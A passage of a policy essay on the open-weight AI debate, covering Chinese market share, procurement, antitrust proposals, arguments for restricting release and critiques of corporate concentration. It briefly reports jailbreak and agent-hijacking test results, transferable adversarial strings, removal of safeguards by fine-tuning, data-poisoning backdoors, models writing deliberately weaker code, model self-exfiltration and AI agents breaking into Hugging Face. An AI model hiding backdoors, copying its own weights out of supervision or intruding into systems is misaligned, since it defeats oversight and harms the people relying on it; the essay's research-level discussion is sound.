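Chinese companies lead in open models. Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer collected much of the evidence in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. In the year to February 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face and American ones for 36.5%. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2% of traffic in late 2024 and nearly 30% at their peaks in 2025. By April 2026 Chinese companies had more than 45% of it. Chinese companies also license their models more generously. Among models with over 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese releases and 29% of American ones came with one of two very permissive licences.

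Quality has improved as well. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months in 2025.

The R Street Institute argues that American restrictions drive users to Chinese open models, because developers in Jakarta or Nairobi will not build on technology that an American official can switch off. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over concerns about hacking, and both models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. The next day the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2, which performed within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price.

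The episode shows that customers want a reliable supply, but it is poor evidence about limits on open weights, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are closed models. Chinese developers gained their lead while American companies were free to publish weights, and kept it after the White House endorsed open models in July 2025. Gupta, Fuller and Speer argue that American companies trail because they publish weights irregularly, so nobody can plan around the next release, and hold back even their older models, partly for fear of distillation. New restrictions would probably make the American position worse, but the freedom to publish has not been enough to improve it.

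Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, also makes a safety argument for catching up. Most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and Hedlin wants the United States to make safer ones a national priority. Tests by an American government institute in 2025 suggest how large the difference in safety could be. When testers used common tricks to get round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were also, on average, 12 times more likely than those built on American models to be hijacked into following an outsider's malicious instructions. Openness was not the cause, because OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model.

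Someone who wants help with a crime can fine-tune away an American open model's refusals, but people who run an agent have no reason to remove its protection against hijacking by outsiders. Better American open models would therefore protect ordinary users more than they would hinder criminals.

### What the government should buy

In February 2025 the Open-Source AI Foundation launched a $10 million advertising campaign urging civilian government agencies to use open-source AI and stop signing contracts for closed systems. It argued that the public should be able to inspect AI that a government uses on its behalf. The demand did not extend to the military.

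BSA asks for less. It wants agencies to judge systems on performance, security and fitness for the task, without excluding those built on open models. It also wants the law to hold organisations responsible for how they use a model, not for how its developer released it. That would put more of the burden on companies that deploy AI, including many of BSA's own members, but would do little about criminals who download a model. In December 2026, BSA was still pressing lawmakers to preserve access to open models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

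The foundation's demand is hard to reconcile with the economic case. If customers should be free to choose the right model for each job, an agency should be able to choose a closed one. The rule's effect would also depend on the definition of "open-source". The Open Source Initiative's definition would exclude Llama and most other open-weight models, leaving agencies with little to buy, while a looser one would let in Kimi K3. The Abundance Institute (2024) had already told the NTIA that drawing such a line in a principled way is difficult, if not impossible, because there could be hundreds of degrees of openness.

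### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute published the most detailed proposal for increasing the American supply of open models. AI companies want to cooperate against the theft and distillation of their models, but competitors who work together risk breaking antitrust law. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) favours a bill to stop that risk from deterring legitimate cooperation. Under the Manhattan Institute proposal, by Gupta, Fuller and Speer, a company could claim protection from antitrust liability only if it committed to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, and each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

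The companies would gain legal room to defend their most advanced models. Everyone else would get a dependable series of American open models, which hosting companies could sell at close to the cost of computing. Publishing would be voluntary, since a company could decline the protection.

The three authors admit that the models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and not so good that they damage the companies' own business. They think some models could meet all three conditions, but only within a narrow range. If Chinese open models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months, as the British estimate suggests, an American company would have to publish a model of roughly that age or younger, probably while still selling something similar. It would also be giving Chinese competitors for free much of what they now obtain by distillation.

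The schedule and the safety test could also conflict. If a developer promises to release a model every six months and to publish only models that pass the test, a failure would force it to miss a release or weaken the test. The companies may not want the protection enough to accept these terms. If most of the cooperation they have in mind is already lawful, the bill mainly removes uncertainty, and a company could reasonably accept some uncertainty rather than give away its models.

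### Keeping Chinese models available

The argument that open models are cheap and free customers from dependence on one supplier also applies to Chinese models, and American start-ups have made it. On 22 July 2026 nearly 200 of them, organised as the Little Tech Association, asked the Trump administration to use targeted safeguards instead of blocking Chinese open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. The Atlantic Council quotes a start-up coalition that called the loss of access "a tax on intelligence", since foreign competitors would still have the models.

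The argument about defence also applies to Chinese models, because GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used against the intruders, is Chinese. A ban on Chinese models would affect American developers too, because some of the largest American open releases of 2026 are built on them.

A ban on foreign models could appeal to someone who wants American models to win, because it would protect American developers' home market, but it would not change what people use in the rest of the world. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that people everywhere will adopt the best models regardless of origin, so American companies should try to match the Chinese ones. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* adds that foreign models will remain available whatever Washington does to American developers. R Street Institute is less sure they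 will, because Beijing appears to be considering limits on overseas access to China's best models. If Beijing imposes those limits, the case for American open models becomes stronger and the argument about a ban matters less.

Even so, people who want a strong American supply of open models can still support keeping Chinese models out of some places. The Manhattan Institute paper cites a 2025 CrowdStrike study in which DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned a politically sensitive subject such as Tibet. In June 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen reported that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. There is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a hidden backdoor in any model. But researchers have shown that as few as 250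 poisoned training documents can create one, and the paper argues that users probably could not verify its absence.

This doubt also weakens the case for open models in general. The July letter argued that openness makes AI safer because many people can examine a model and find its faults. If examination can't rule out a backdoor in a Chinese model, it can't rule one out in an American model either, and users of both must partly trust the developer. Published weights still let people run a model without sending their data to China, and test its behaviour as much as they like.

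Congress has begun to treat the two causes separately. In September 2026 it advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A narrow rule, such as one keeping Chinese models out of power grids and government offices, would leave most of the economic argument intact, but a general ban would deprive American businesses of the cheap alternatives that the letter's signatories say they need. The signatories left China out of their letter and so avoided saying which of these policies they would accept.

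## The case for restricting the release of dangerous models

The companies behind the July 2026 letter conceded that a developer loses control of a model once its weights are public. Groups that want limits agree, and argue that because nobody can take back a published model, developers should have to be confident it is safe before releasing it. They say such confidence may be impossible for the most capable models.

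Four campaign groups have made versions of this case. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies the dangers of AI more intelligent than people. The Center for AI Policy is an advocacy group in Washington. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, and PauseAI is a volunteer movement that organises protests. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough version. The paper was led by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and has more than 20 authors, who did not all endorse every claim.

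Seger and colleagues thought that publishing AI models had done far more good than harm up to 2023, and said they were not claiming that existing models were too risky. MIRI took the same view in *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), and both were arguing about models that did not exist yet.

### Release is irreversible

Publishing a model can't be undone, whereas a developer that waits can still publish later. Waiting can therefore make sense even when current evidence slightly favours release.

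MIRI called release "an irreversible action" and argued that testing beforehand may not be enough, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model, through better prompts, extra software around it or further training. A developer that keeps its model closed can test it again whenever someone discovers a new technique, but one that is about to release its model would have to test for techniques that nobody has invented yet.

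Delaying a model's release also delays its benefits. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Withers (2024) agreed that release is effectively irreversible but noted that a model matters less once someone publishes a better one. This may limit the harm from a model that gives rude or biased answers, since most users will move on. It is less reassuring when a model can help someone make a weapon, because the better model will probably help more.

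Weights can also become public through leaks. In early 2023 Meta shared the original LLaMA only with approved researchers, and someone leaked it within about a week. Seger and colleagues expected more leaks, because a large model's weights fit in a file that is easy to share. The argument that release is irreversible therefore supports strict security at closed companies as much as limits on publication.

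### Safeguards come off

Some safeguards are separate programs that check what goes into a model or comes out of it. The open image model Stable Diffusion came with such a filter, and Seger and colleagues note that users could remove it by deleting a single line of code. Refusals that a developer trains into the model take more work to remove, but fine-tuning does it cheaply.

Open weights also help attackers break closed models. Researchers used Vicuna, an open model, to develop strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests, and the strings also worked on GPT-4 and other closed models from Google and Anthropic. The Center for Democracy & Technology counted such research as a benefit of open models because it exposes weaknesses in closed ones, while Seger and colleagues counted it as a danger. Who is right depends on whether the companies with closed models can fix the weaknesses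 before criminals use them.

Seger and colleagues, like the Center for Democracy & Technology, thought open models were only loosely comparable to open-source software. They noted that a model's faults are often hard to fix, and that an attacker has good reason not to install a fix.

They also conceded that making a model more dangerous by fine-tuning is harder than removing a safeguard such as a filter, because the attacker needs suitable data, computing power and expertise. The model's capabilities at release therefore matter most. After users disabled the Stable Diffusion filter, its developer removed inappropriate images from the training data of later versions. EleutherAI applied the same reasoning when it worked on filtering out biological weapons material, so the two sides largely agree on what a careful developer should do in this respect.

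MIRI worries less about criminals than about AI that acts on its own. Large developers watch for self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to a place where nobody supervises it. MIRI said the models of 2024 probably could not do this. It thought the best laboratories might eventually learn to prevent it, but anyone can run a model with public weights without those precautions.

The comparison assumes that closed developers will be good at controlling their models. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, one of the largest closed developers, broke into Hugging Face. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably do what people want, so hobbyists would not be undermining control that the big companies already have.

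### Capability keeps rising

In 2023 Seger and colleagues judged that AI arguably did not yet pose the most extreme risks. They cited Anthropic's estimate that its models could help someone misuse biology within two to three years, which would mean 2025 or 2026. Later studies of biological and cyber risk provide evidence on whether that happened. Researchers can also check how quickly open models catch up with closed ones.

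MIRI compared GPT-3.5, which OpenAI finished in March 2022, with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from December 2023 that seemed about as good. MIRI warned that the comparison was naive, but concluded from it that open models trailed closed ones by about two years. Withers expected the gap to widen, because training was becoming more expensive, companies were publishing less about their methods, and good training data was running short.

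*Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, reported a British finding that the gap between open and closed models at hacking had narrowed during the year. The estimated gap of four to seven months covers only hacking, so it isn't directly comparable with MIRI's estimate. Still, if a closed model shows a dangerous ability today, an open model with the same ability may be available to download in about half a year.

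The cost of training a model with a given ability also falls. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and by September 2022 a company could in theory train an equally good model for $450,000. MIRI estimated that the computing power needed generally halves every eight months, which would reduce it to an eighth after two years. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to report to the government. On MIRI's estimate, a model trained two years later with 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would be as capable as one at that threshold, but its developer would not have to report it.

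### A rule before the danger

These arguments could also justify waiting until a dangerous model appears, but MIRI wants a rule sooner because the first dangerous open model may not look dangerous when it is released. Developers have often discovered what a model could do only after training it. A government that acts after such a discovery can stop the next release but can't undo the one that has already happened.

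MIRI said that its main purpose in writing to the government in 2024 was "setting a good precedent for future systems". It wanted developers to have to show that publishing a model is safe, whereas openness groups want the government to show that publication is dangerous before restricting it. There is little evidence either way about a new model, so whichever side has the burden of proof will usually lose. MIRI argued that the burden should fall on developers because they "should not be allowed to impose extreme risks onto the non-consenting public".

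Alexander shares much of the worry but would not campaign for a ban in advance. He expects open models to help criminals. Because governments resist preparing for disasters and overreact after them, he thinks a ban would follow without a campaign after hackers did billions of dollars of damage or someone killed two people with an anthrax attack that AI had helped to plan. He would rather save safety groups' limited influence for the danger of AI taking control, where he expects no early warning.

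Alexander admits that biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack before a large one became possible. Even if a small attack did come first, anyone who wanted the model would already have it by the time the government was alarmed, and might use it in a second attack. The plan therefore works only if the models public by then cannot yet do something much worse. That may well be true for hacking, but it is risky to assume it for biology.

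### What would replace publication

Restrictions would be easier to accept if people could get the benefits of openness in other ways. Seger and colleagues proposed releasing models in stages and giving researchers and auditors access to a model's internals without publishing them. For dangerous but useful systems, they suggested that a trusted operator could run the system on everyone's behalf. For example, a laboratory could keep control of a drug-discovery model that might also design poisons, and share only the medicines it produces.

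Seger and colleagues also doubted that publication spreads power as widely as its supporters believe. The original developer can build the best outside improvements into its own products and hire the people who made them. Publication also gives the wider public almost no say in how companies develop AI, so they looked to regulation, citizens' assemblies or public representatives on company boards for that.

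MIRI similarly conceded that open access lets many more researchers study how models work, and counted this in favour of making current models more open. For later models, it wanted the government to pay for limited access.

These alternatives suit researchers better than customers. A company that depends on a closed model can lose it overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. Hugging Face needed a model that would not refuse to analyse an attack. Seger and colleagues acknowledged that their alternatives have shortcomings and that companies might use safety as an excuse to hold back competitors.

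### From the street to the Commerce Department

Protests about AI began in the spring of 2023. PauseAI gathered outside a Microsoft office in Brussels on 23 May to ask for an international summit and a pause in AI development (PauseAI 2023). The first street protest against open weights seems to have been on 29 September, outside Meta's office in San Francisco. PauseAI lists that protest among its past events but marks it as not officially its own.

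insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023) carries the announcement. The organiser, Holly Elmore, wanted Meta to stop publishing weights, a practice the protesters called "irreversible proliferation", and wanted governments to regulate AI as they regulate medicines and aircraft. The protesters pointed out that Meta had also published a version of Llama 2 with no safety training at all, so users of that version had nothing to remove. After the protest, IEEE Spectrum, a magazine for engineers, reported the opposing view that only an open approach can make AI trustworthy, in an article quoted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*.

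*Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29)*, the call to join the demonstration, described Meta's existing models as "fundamentally unsafe". This went further than Seger and colleagues or MIRI, and it made the protest easier to dismiss because nobody had caused a catastrophe with Llama 2. The stronger complaint was about Meta's promise to keep publishing whatever it built next.

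Elmore put the cost of protests of this kind at about $2,000 each, not counting her salary. She gave the figure in a comment on *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, a post about further protests that October.

The groups made more detailed demands in March 2024, in reply to the NTIA's February request for comments on open models. MIRI asked for the following:

- Developers should publish weights only if they can be confident that this will not cause significant harm.
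- Outside evaluators should help test whether a model gives meaningful assistance to someone planning an attack, with every available technique for improving it.
- Regulators should be able to monitor and audit developers.
- A regulator should have the power to change legal thresholds quickly, and should base them on forecasts of the technology.
- The government should support limited access for researchers and better ways of measuring what models can do.

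In *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), the Center for AI Policy recommended that the government become better at predicting when highly capable AI will arrive and "prevent the model weights of high-risk AI models from becoming widely available". That July, the NTIA decided to monitor open models without restricting them, which was close to the first recommendation but rejected the second for the time being.

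### From testing to a halt

The demands differ greatly in how much room they leave for open models.

| Demand | What it means for a developer | Who has supported it |
|---|---|---|
| A pause in frontier development | It may not train a more powerful model at all | PauseAI since 2023 |
| No release above a threshold of danger | It must keep a dangerous model's weights private | MIRI and the Center for AI Policy in 2024 |
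| Testing before release | It must check what others could turn the model into | Seger and colleagues, MIRI |
| Licensing | It needs official permission to publish | Seger and colleagues, as one option |
| Liability | It may have to pay for harm it should have foreseen | Seger and colleagues, as one option |
| The same duties for open and closed models | It gets no exemption for publishing | Trivedi and Meysenburg, who favour open models |

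Seger and colleagues wanted testers to fine-tune the model themselves to see how dangerous a modified version could be. The developer would have to be willing to keep the weights private if the risks outweighed the benefits. They expected that some developers would not do this voluntarily, or would choose friendly evaluators, so they wanted governments to enforce these steps.

Liability leaves the decision to release a model to the developer and applies only after harm has occurred. It is also hard to apply when a criminal uses the model to cause the harm. Seger and colleagues cited a 1999 ruling by a federal court in New York that gun makers had a duty to take reasonable steps to keep guns from likely criminals. New York's highest court rejected that duty in 2001, so the precedent is weak. Seger and colleagues treated liability as an addition to regulation, since only regulation can stop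 a model before its release. The dispute over liability and regulation became a practical one with SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, falls between the stricter and looser demands. It proposes releasing weights in tiers instead of treating openness as a goal in itself.

MIRI has moved furthest toward restricting AI. By July 2025 its researchers had written a paper on the tools governments would need to slow or stop AI progress, which Clark (2025) summarized in *Import AI 421*. The paper's long list included limits on releasing powerful open-weight models and closer inspection of AI companies. That year MIRI's leaders also published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title implies that keeping the weights private would make little difference.

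The Future of Life Institute has always focused more on development than on release. In March 2023 it organised an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In September 2026, after several heads of state called for control of frontier AI, its policy director responded by demanding that companies limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*). By 2025 the Center for AI Policy was supporting tests of the AI that the federal government buys.

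The gap between Seger and supporters of open models narrowed. In July 2024 she co-wrote a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, with Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI and 16 others. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer et al.) concluded that the ideological conflict between "pro-open" and "anti-open" camps was receding.

In 2026 Alexander had the impression that most AI safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral" on open weights, and he knew of none that made the subject central to its work. He named no neutral groups and acknowledged that he might have missed something. A few organisations had proposed policies that would end open models, but described this as a side effect. PauseAI's proposed pause fits that description. The Future of Life Institute's September demand would apply to both open and closed developers.

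By July 2026, safety campaigners who had once tried to stop Meta from publishing its models were mostly trying to slow the companies that don't publish theirs. That month, four days after companies published an open letter on open weights, employees of frontier AI companies published their own, *Pacing the Frontier*, with support from two AI policy nonprofits. More than 1,300 people signed. They asked the US government to back an international effort to slow frontier development, according to Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*.

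### Would a threshold amount to a ban?

Opponents say that a narrow-sounding threshold would in practice prohibit every capable open model. MIRI's own submission supports this claim. In it, MIRI describes a test that a model passes if a skilled evaluator tries hard to get dangerous help from it and fails. But MIRI also says that nobody can currently establish the true limits of a model's abilities, and that someone could probably fine-tune away any guarantee. If a regulator took both statements seriously, no powerful model would qualify.

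Legal duties on developers can also restrict open release without setting any threshold. Just Security, a law and policy journal, warns that export controls on open models would make developers check who their users are, which would defeat the purpose of releasing a file that anyone can download.

Opponents also distrust whoever would decide which models to restrict. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set federal safety rules for large AI developers. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the first analysis he saw found no threat to open source in the bill as written, but still condemned the bill because a regulator could later change the thresholds. Mowshowitz replied that no law can deal with catastrophic risk while letting anyone publish any open model, whatever the consequences.

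He is right about that, and people who demand a complete exemption should say that they accept the risk. But his reply doesn't settle who should be able to change the thresholds, or on what evidence. MIRI wants a regulator that can lower them quickly, based on forecasts. That would keep the law up to date, but it is also the power that developers of open models would fear most.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule that controlled the weights of the most advanced models but exempted any model already published; the Trump administration soon abandoned it. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the department's reasoning that the benefits of published weights "currently outweigh the risks". The rule did not ban open models, so a company could escape the controls by publishing the weights they were meant to protect.

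Seger and colleagues argued that a threshold can delay publication without forbidding it. They wrote that some models would be too risky to publish "at least initially", but might become safe later as society improved its defences. A model that can find flaws in today's software is less dangerous after companies have used it to fix them. Defenders can benefit from a delay against hacking, but they may need much longer to prepare for biological attacks. Developers would also need to know what would end the delay, or it could last indefinitely.

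### Releases abroad

Restrictions in one country do not stop developers in another, so an American limit on publication would not have prevented the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) told the NTIA that limits on open models would not reduce the risk and would make the United States less competitive. Since then the best open models have become Chinese, and China's president, Xi Jinping, has publicly called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" in AI, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports.

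Keeping such models out of the country would also be difficult. A Semafor columnist argued in July 2026 that trying to enforce a ban on Chinese open models would be futile, and that governments should instead prepare for a world in which anyone can download powerful AI without guardrails. Washington could not count on its allies either. *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), published by the British think tank Chatham House, advised the United Kingdom not to follow if the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese AI.

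In 2024, when American companies led in open models, Withers argued that their releases were helping to create the foreign competition that people now cite as a reason not to restrict them. The United States was restricting exports of advanced chips to keep China from training powerful AI, while Meta was giving away models that Chinese laboratories might not have been able to train themselves. Leading Chinese laboratories had already used the design and training process of Meta's Llama to build models of similar quality.

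The reply is weaker now that Chinese laboratories are ahead in open models, but it still applies to American models that are better than anything available for download. If an American company published a model at the closed frontier, everyone would gain about four to seven months of progress in hacking, on the British estimate, whereas a model no better than the latest Chinese release would add little risk. Withers suggested encouraging the spread of American models that are level with Chinese ones or slightly ahead, and discouraging the spread of the most advanced.

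Such a policy would preserve time for warning. Alexander thinks that if developers of closed models stay about six months ahead of open models, they can use that time to warn the public and prepare defences. He uses this to argue that open models pose a limited threat of AI takeover, but it is also a reason for American companies not to release models that would end that lead. The policy would not keep dangerous models off the internet, because the limit on what they could release would rise with every Chinese release.

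Other replies focus on the means of building a model rather than its publication. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control once weights are public. Amodei wants chip controls, mandatory safety testing and action against distillation. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* objects that these remedies favour companies that already own the computing power. Chip controls also can't recall a model that a Chinese company has already trained.

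For groups that want a halt, the same objection is a reason to seek an international agreement. Xi may have given them an opening when he called for AI to remain under human control in a July 2026 speech in Shanghai. But Chatham House judged that China was also competing for influence over the world's rules on AI, and that both governments cared more about who may have the models than about what the models do. An agreement to restrict release would require China to give up open models, a field in which it leads, while an agreement to slow the most advanced models would mostly affect the leading American companies, whose employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

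## The case that open versus closed is the wrong question

Some nonprofits decline to campaign for or against open weights. They think the argument over who may download a model distracts governments from who owns the computers and data behind it, and from what AI already does to tenants, patients and workers. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, makes this case most fully. Access Now, which defends digital rights around the world, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington, hold much of the same view.

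The theory comes largely from David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, who wrote the 2023 working paper *Open (For Business)* and published a later version in *Nature* in 2024 as *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed*. Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, co-founded AI Now, and West helps to run it. The three argued that powerful companies were using claims about openness to shape policy in both directions. Some promised that open AI would bring innovation and democracy, and others warned that it was unsafe, but neither claim obliged the government to do anything about how few companies dominate the industry.

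An opinion piece in Truthout made a similar complaint about the two open letters of July 2026, one defending open weights and the other asking for slower frontier development. The writer argued that both letters assumed private companies would keep owning AI and public institutions would pay for it and adopt it. If both campaigns succeeded, a few companies would keep the most advanced systems and help write the rules for them, while customizable models spread through the rest of the economy.

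### What a downloaded model still depends on

Widder, Whittaker and West divided openness into three qualities. Transparency means outsiders can check the code, documentation and data. Reusability means they are able and licensed to reuse them, and extensibility means they can build on a finished model, for example by fine-tuning it. Published weights allow a good deal of extensibility but little transparency. The American Civil Liberties Union and two other groups adopted these distinctions when they co-signed the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Coalition Comments to NTIA on Open-Source AI Systems* (2024).

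A model with all three qualities still needs computing power. Wladawsky-Berger (2023), a technology blogger, quotes the working paper's claim that the resources AI requires are "currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies". *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of the NTIA's 2024 report on open models, notes that in January 2023 a federal task force requested $2.6 billion over six years for a national computing service for AI researchers. Meta alone expected to spend more than $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, about 16 times the average yearly amount requested for the service. Meta planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while leading universities had hundreds.

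Most companies that want to offer a model to many customers rent computers from cloud providers, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate that market. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and its co-signers pointed out that these providers also develop closed models. They host open models by choice, so they could make a rival's model more expensive or harder to use. They can also profit from open models. In 2023 a reporter asked Microsoft why it supported Meta's Llama 2, which might reduce the value of OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested. A spokesperson replied that offering a choice of models would help Microsoft remain the cloud service that AI developers turn to.

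A company that runs a popular closed chatbot can also study what people ask and which answers they reject, and use this to train its next model. An open model's developer usually gets none of this information, so the lack of monitoring that worries safety groups is also a commercial disadvantage.

Large companies also have an advantage in distribution, because they can put a model into products that people already use. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) found that Google and Microsoft were doing this, and that the big technology companies had invested in many of the smaller ones. Even Hugging Face had taken money from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and five other large technology companies.

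Vipra and Korinek expected one or a few companies to dominate the most capable models, because training is expensive and each extra use is cheap. They expected intense competition among models behind the frontier. Events since then partly support both predictions. China's lead in open models suggests that publishing models has spread some power. But hosting companies sell access to these models at close to the cost of computing, so much of what customers pay goes to whoever sells the chips and the server time.

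Concern about concentration has persisted since open weights became widely available. In November 2026, more than three years later, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that a few dominant AI companies could capture a disproportionate share of the technology's gains, according to The Tribune's *AIs biggest risk lies in concentration of capital and power*. Barr was talking about the industry as a whole.

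### What large companies gain by publishing

When a company publishes a model, outside programmers find ways to run it more cheaply, and the company can use their improvements in its own products for free. Widder, Whittaker and West wrote that technology companies once fought open-source software as a threat, but later embraced it as a way to set standards while "benefiting from the free labor of open source contributors". The NTIA thought something similar could happen with AI.

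Standards matter because people who have learned one company's tools tend to keep using them. Google published TensorFlow and Facebook published PyTorch, both software for building AI models, and the policy researcher Alex Engler argued in 2021 that this may have strengthened both companies' positions. In a memo leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer argued that the way to succeed in AI was to own the open-source ecosystem. Vipra and Korinek list possible gains for such a company, including talented recruits, loyal users and influence over the direction of the field. The company could also stop publishing once enough people depended on its models, since few smaller developers could afford to train the next version themselves.

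Openness can also help a company resist regulation. If hundreds of start-ups build on one company's model, the market looks more competitive than it is, and the NTIA listed this false impression as a risk of publishing weights. A company facing an antitrust investigation could point to those start-ups as evidence that it has rivals. Companies can also argue for lighter rules because they give their models away. The AI Now Institute describes a related lobbying effort to put the legal burden on businesses that build applications and exempt the developers of general-purpose models. It cites *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, a January 2025 essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Mozilla's March 2024 letter made a milder version of the same request.

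These arguments show that companies benefit from publishing their models, but they don't rule out a public benefit. The NTIA noted in the same chapter that open-source software has added trillions of dollars to the world economy. The stronger complaint is that people who rely on a company's models have no say in whether it keeps publishing them.

### AI Now's programme

*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and West 2025) sets out what AI Now wants instead. It draws on a "zero-trust" approach that AI Now developed with EPIC and the campaign group Accountable Tech in 2023. Under this approach, agencies would first enforce existing laws, and companies would have to prove at every stage that their systems work and do no harm. MIRI also wants to put the burden of proof on developers, but it is worried about catastrophe, whereas AI Now is mostly worried about what companies do with ordinary systems.

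AI Now wants to ban some uses outright, because it thinks that audits and risk assessments have often strengthened the companies that carry them out. Its list of possible bans includes using AI to:

- detect people's emotions or give them social scores
- deny health insurance claims
- replace public school teachers
- set prices or wages with surveillance data
- make sexually explicit or election-related deepfakes

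AI Now would give developers of general-purpose models no broad exemption, whether or not they published their weights, and would require them to describe their training data in detail on their websites. This would be a small demand on EleutherAI, which publishes its datasets, but a large one on a company that publishes only weights. On this point, AI Now asks more of open-weight companies than many openness groups do.

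The institute also wants outsiders to test AI systems. It criticizes OpenAI for releasing GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without the usual safety documentation, which OpenAI justified by saying the model was not at the frontier. Government agencies would need staff who can investigate AI. In January 2025 only two federal agencies, the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, were known to have such staff, and both have since lost many of them.

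Other proposals would limit companies' power directly. One would bar the largest cloud providers from investing in or partnering with AI start-ups that compete with them. The Justice Department proposed something similar for Google in its search monopoly case in 2024, but later revised the proposal. Another would bar companies that repeatedly break the law from selling AI to the government.

Besides relying on regulators, AI Now wants unions and local campaigns to influence whether AI is used at all, a question that publishing weights does not address. Nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care company, blocked software that underestimated how sick patients were and how many nurses they needed. In Pennsylvania, a union negotiated a board of state workers to oversee the government's use of generative AI. Campaigners in the Netherlands and Chile won pauses in data centre construction.

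### Public computing and public money

The groups are not hostile to openness. In October 2024 the AI Now Institute published a chapter on European policy that calls openness "a cornerstone" of efforts to reverse corporate consolidation, but not a cure. The chapter supports Mozilla's idea of "public AI" and asks governments to pay for shared computing power, open datasets and university research. Projects that receive public money would have to accept conditions such as open licences and public oversight. Without such conditions, public money for open models could end up going to the companies that rent out the computers.

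Access Now took a similar position in its *Oral Statement* (2026), delivered at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July. It asked for "meaningful openness" alongside safeguards, so that countries outside the rich world could build their own technical skills. It also asked for binding rules on surveillance and a halt to AI tools that facilitate violations of humanitarian law. It argued that people need agency as well as access. A country that downloads an American or Chinese model has access, but it still needs its own engineers and computers before it can decide how the next model should work.

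Some foundations have begun to fund this broader agenda. In October 2025 ten of them launched Humanity AI and committed $500 million over five years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025). Members include the Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Packard foundations and the Omidyar Network. Each must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, work, personal security and the protection of artists. The members planned to pool money in 2026 in a fund run by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors.

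None of the five areas is about model weights, although the Mozilla Foundation is a member and its director, Nabiha Syed, wants AI systems to be "open by design". John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, said the stakes were too high to leave decisions to "a handful of companies and leaders within them". The commitment averages $100 million a year, about a seventieth of what Meta expected to spend on chips in 2024. That can pay for research, lawsuits and organising, but not for a public alternative to the companies' data centres.

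### Where published weights still matter

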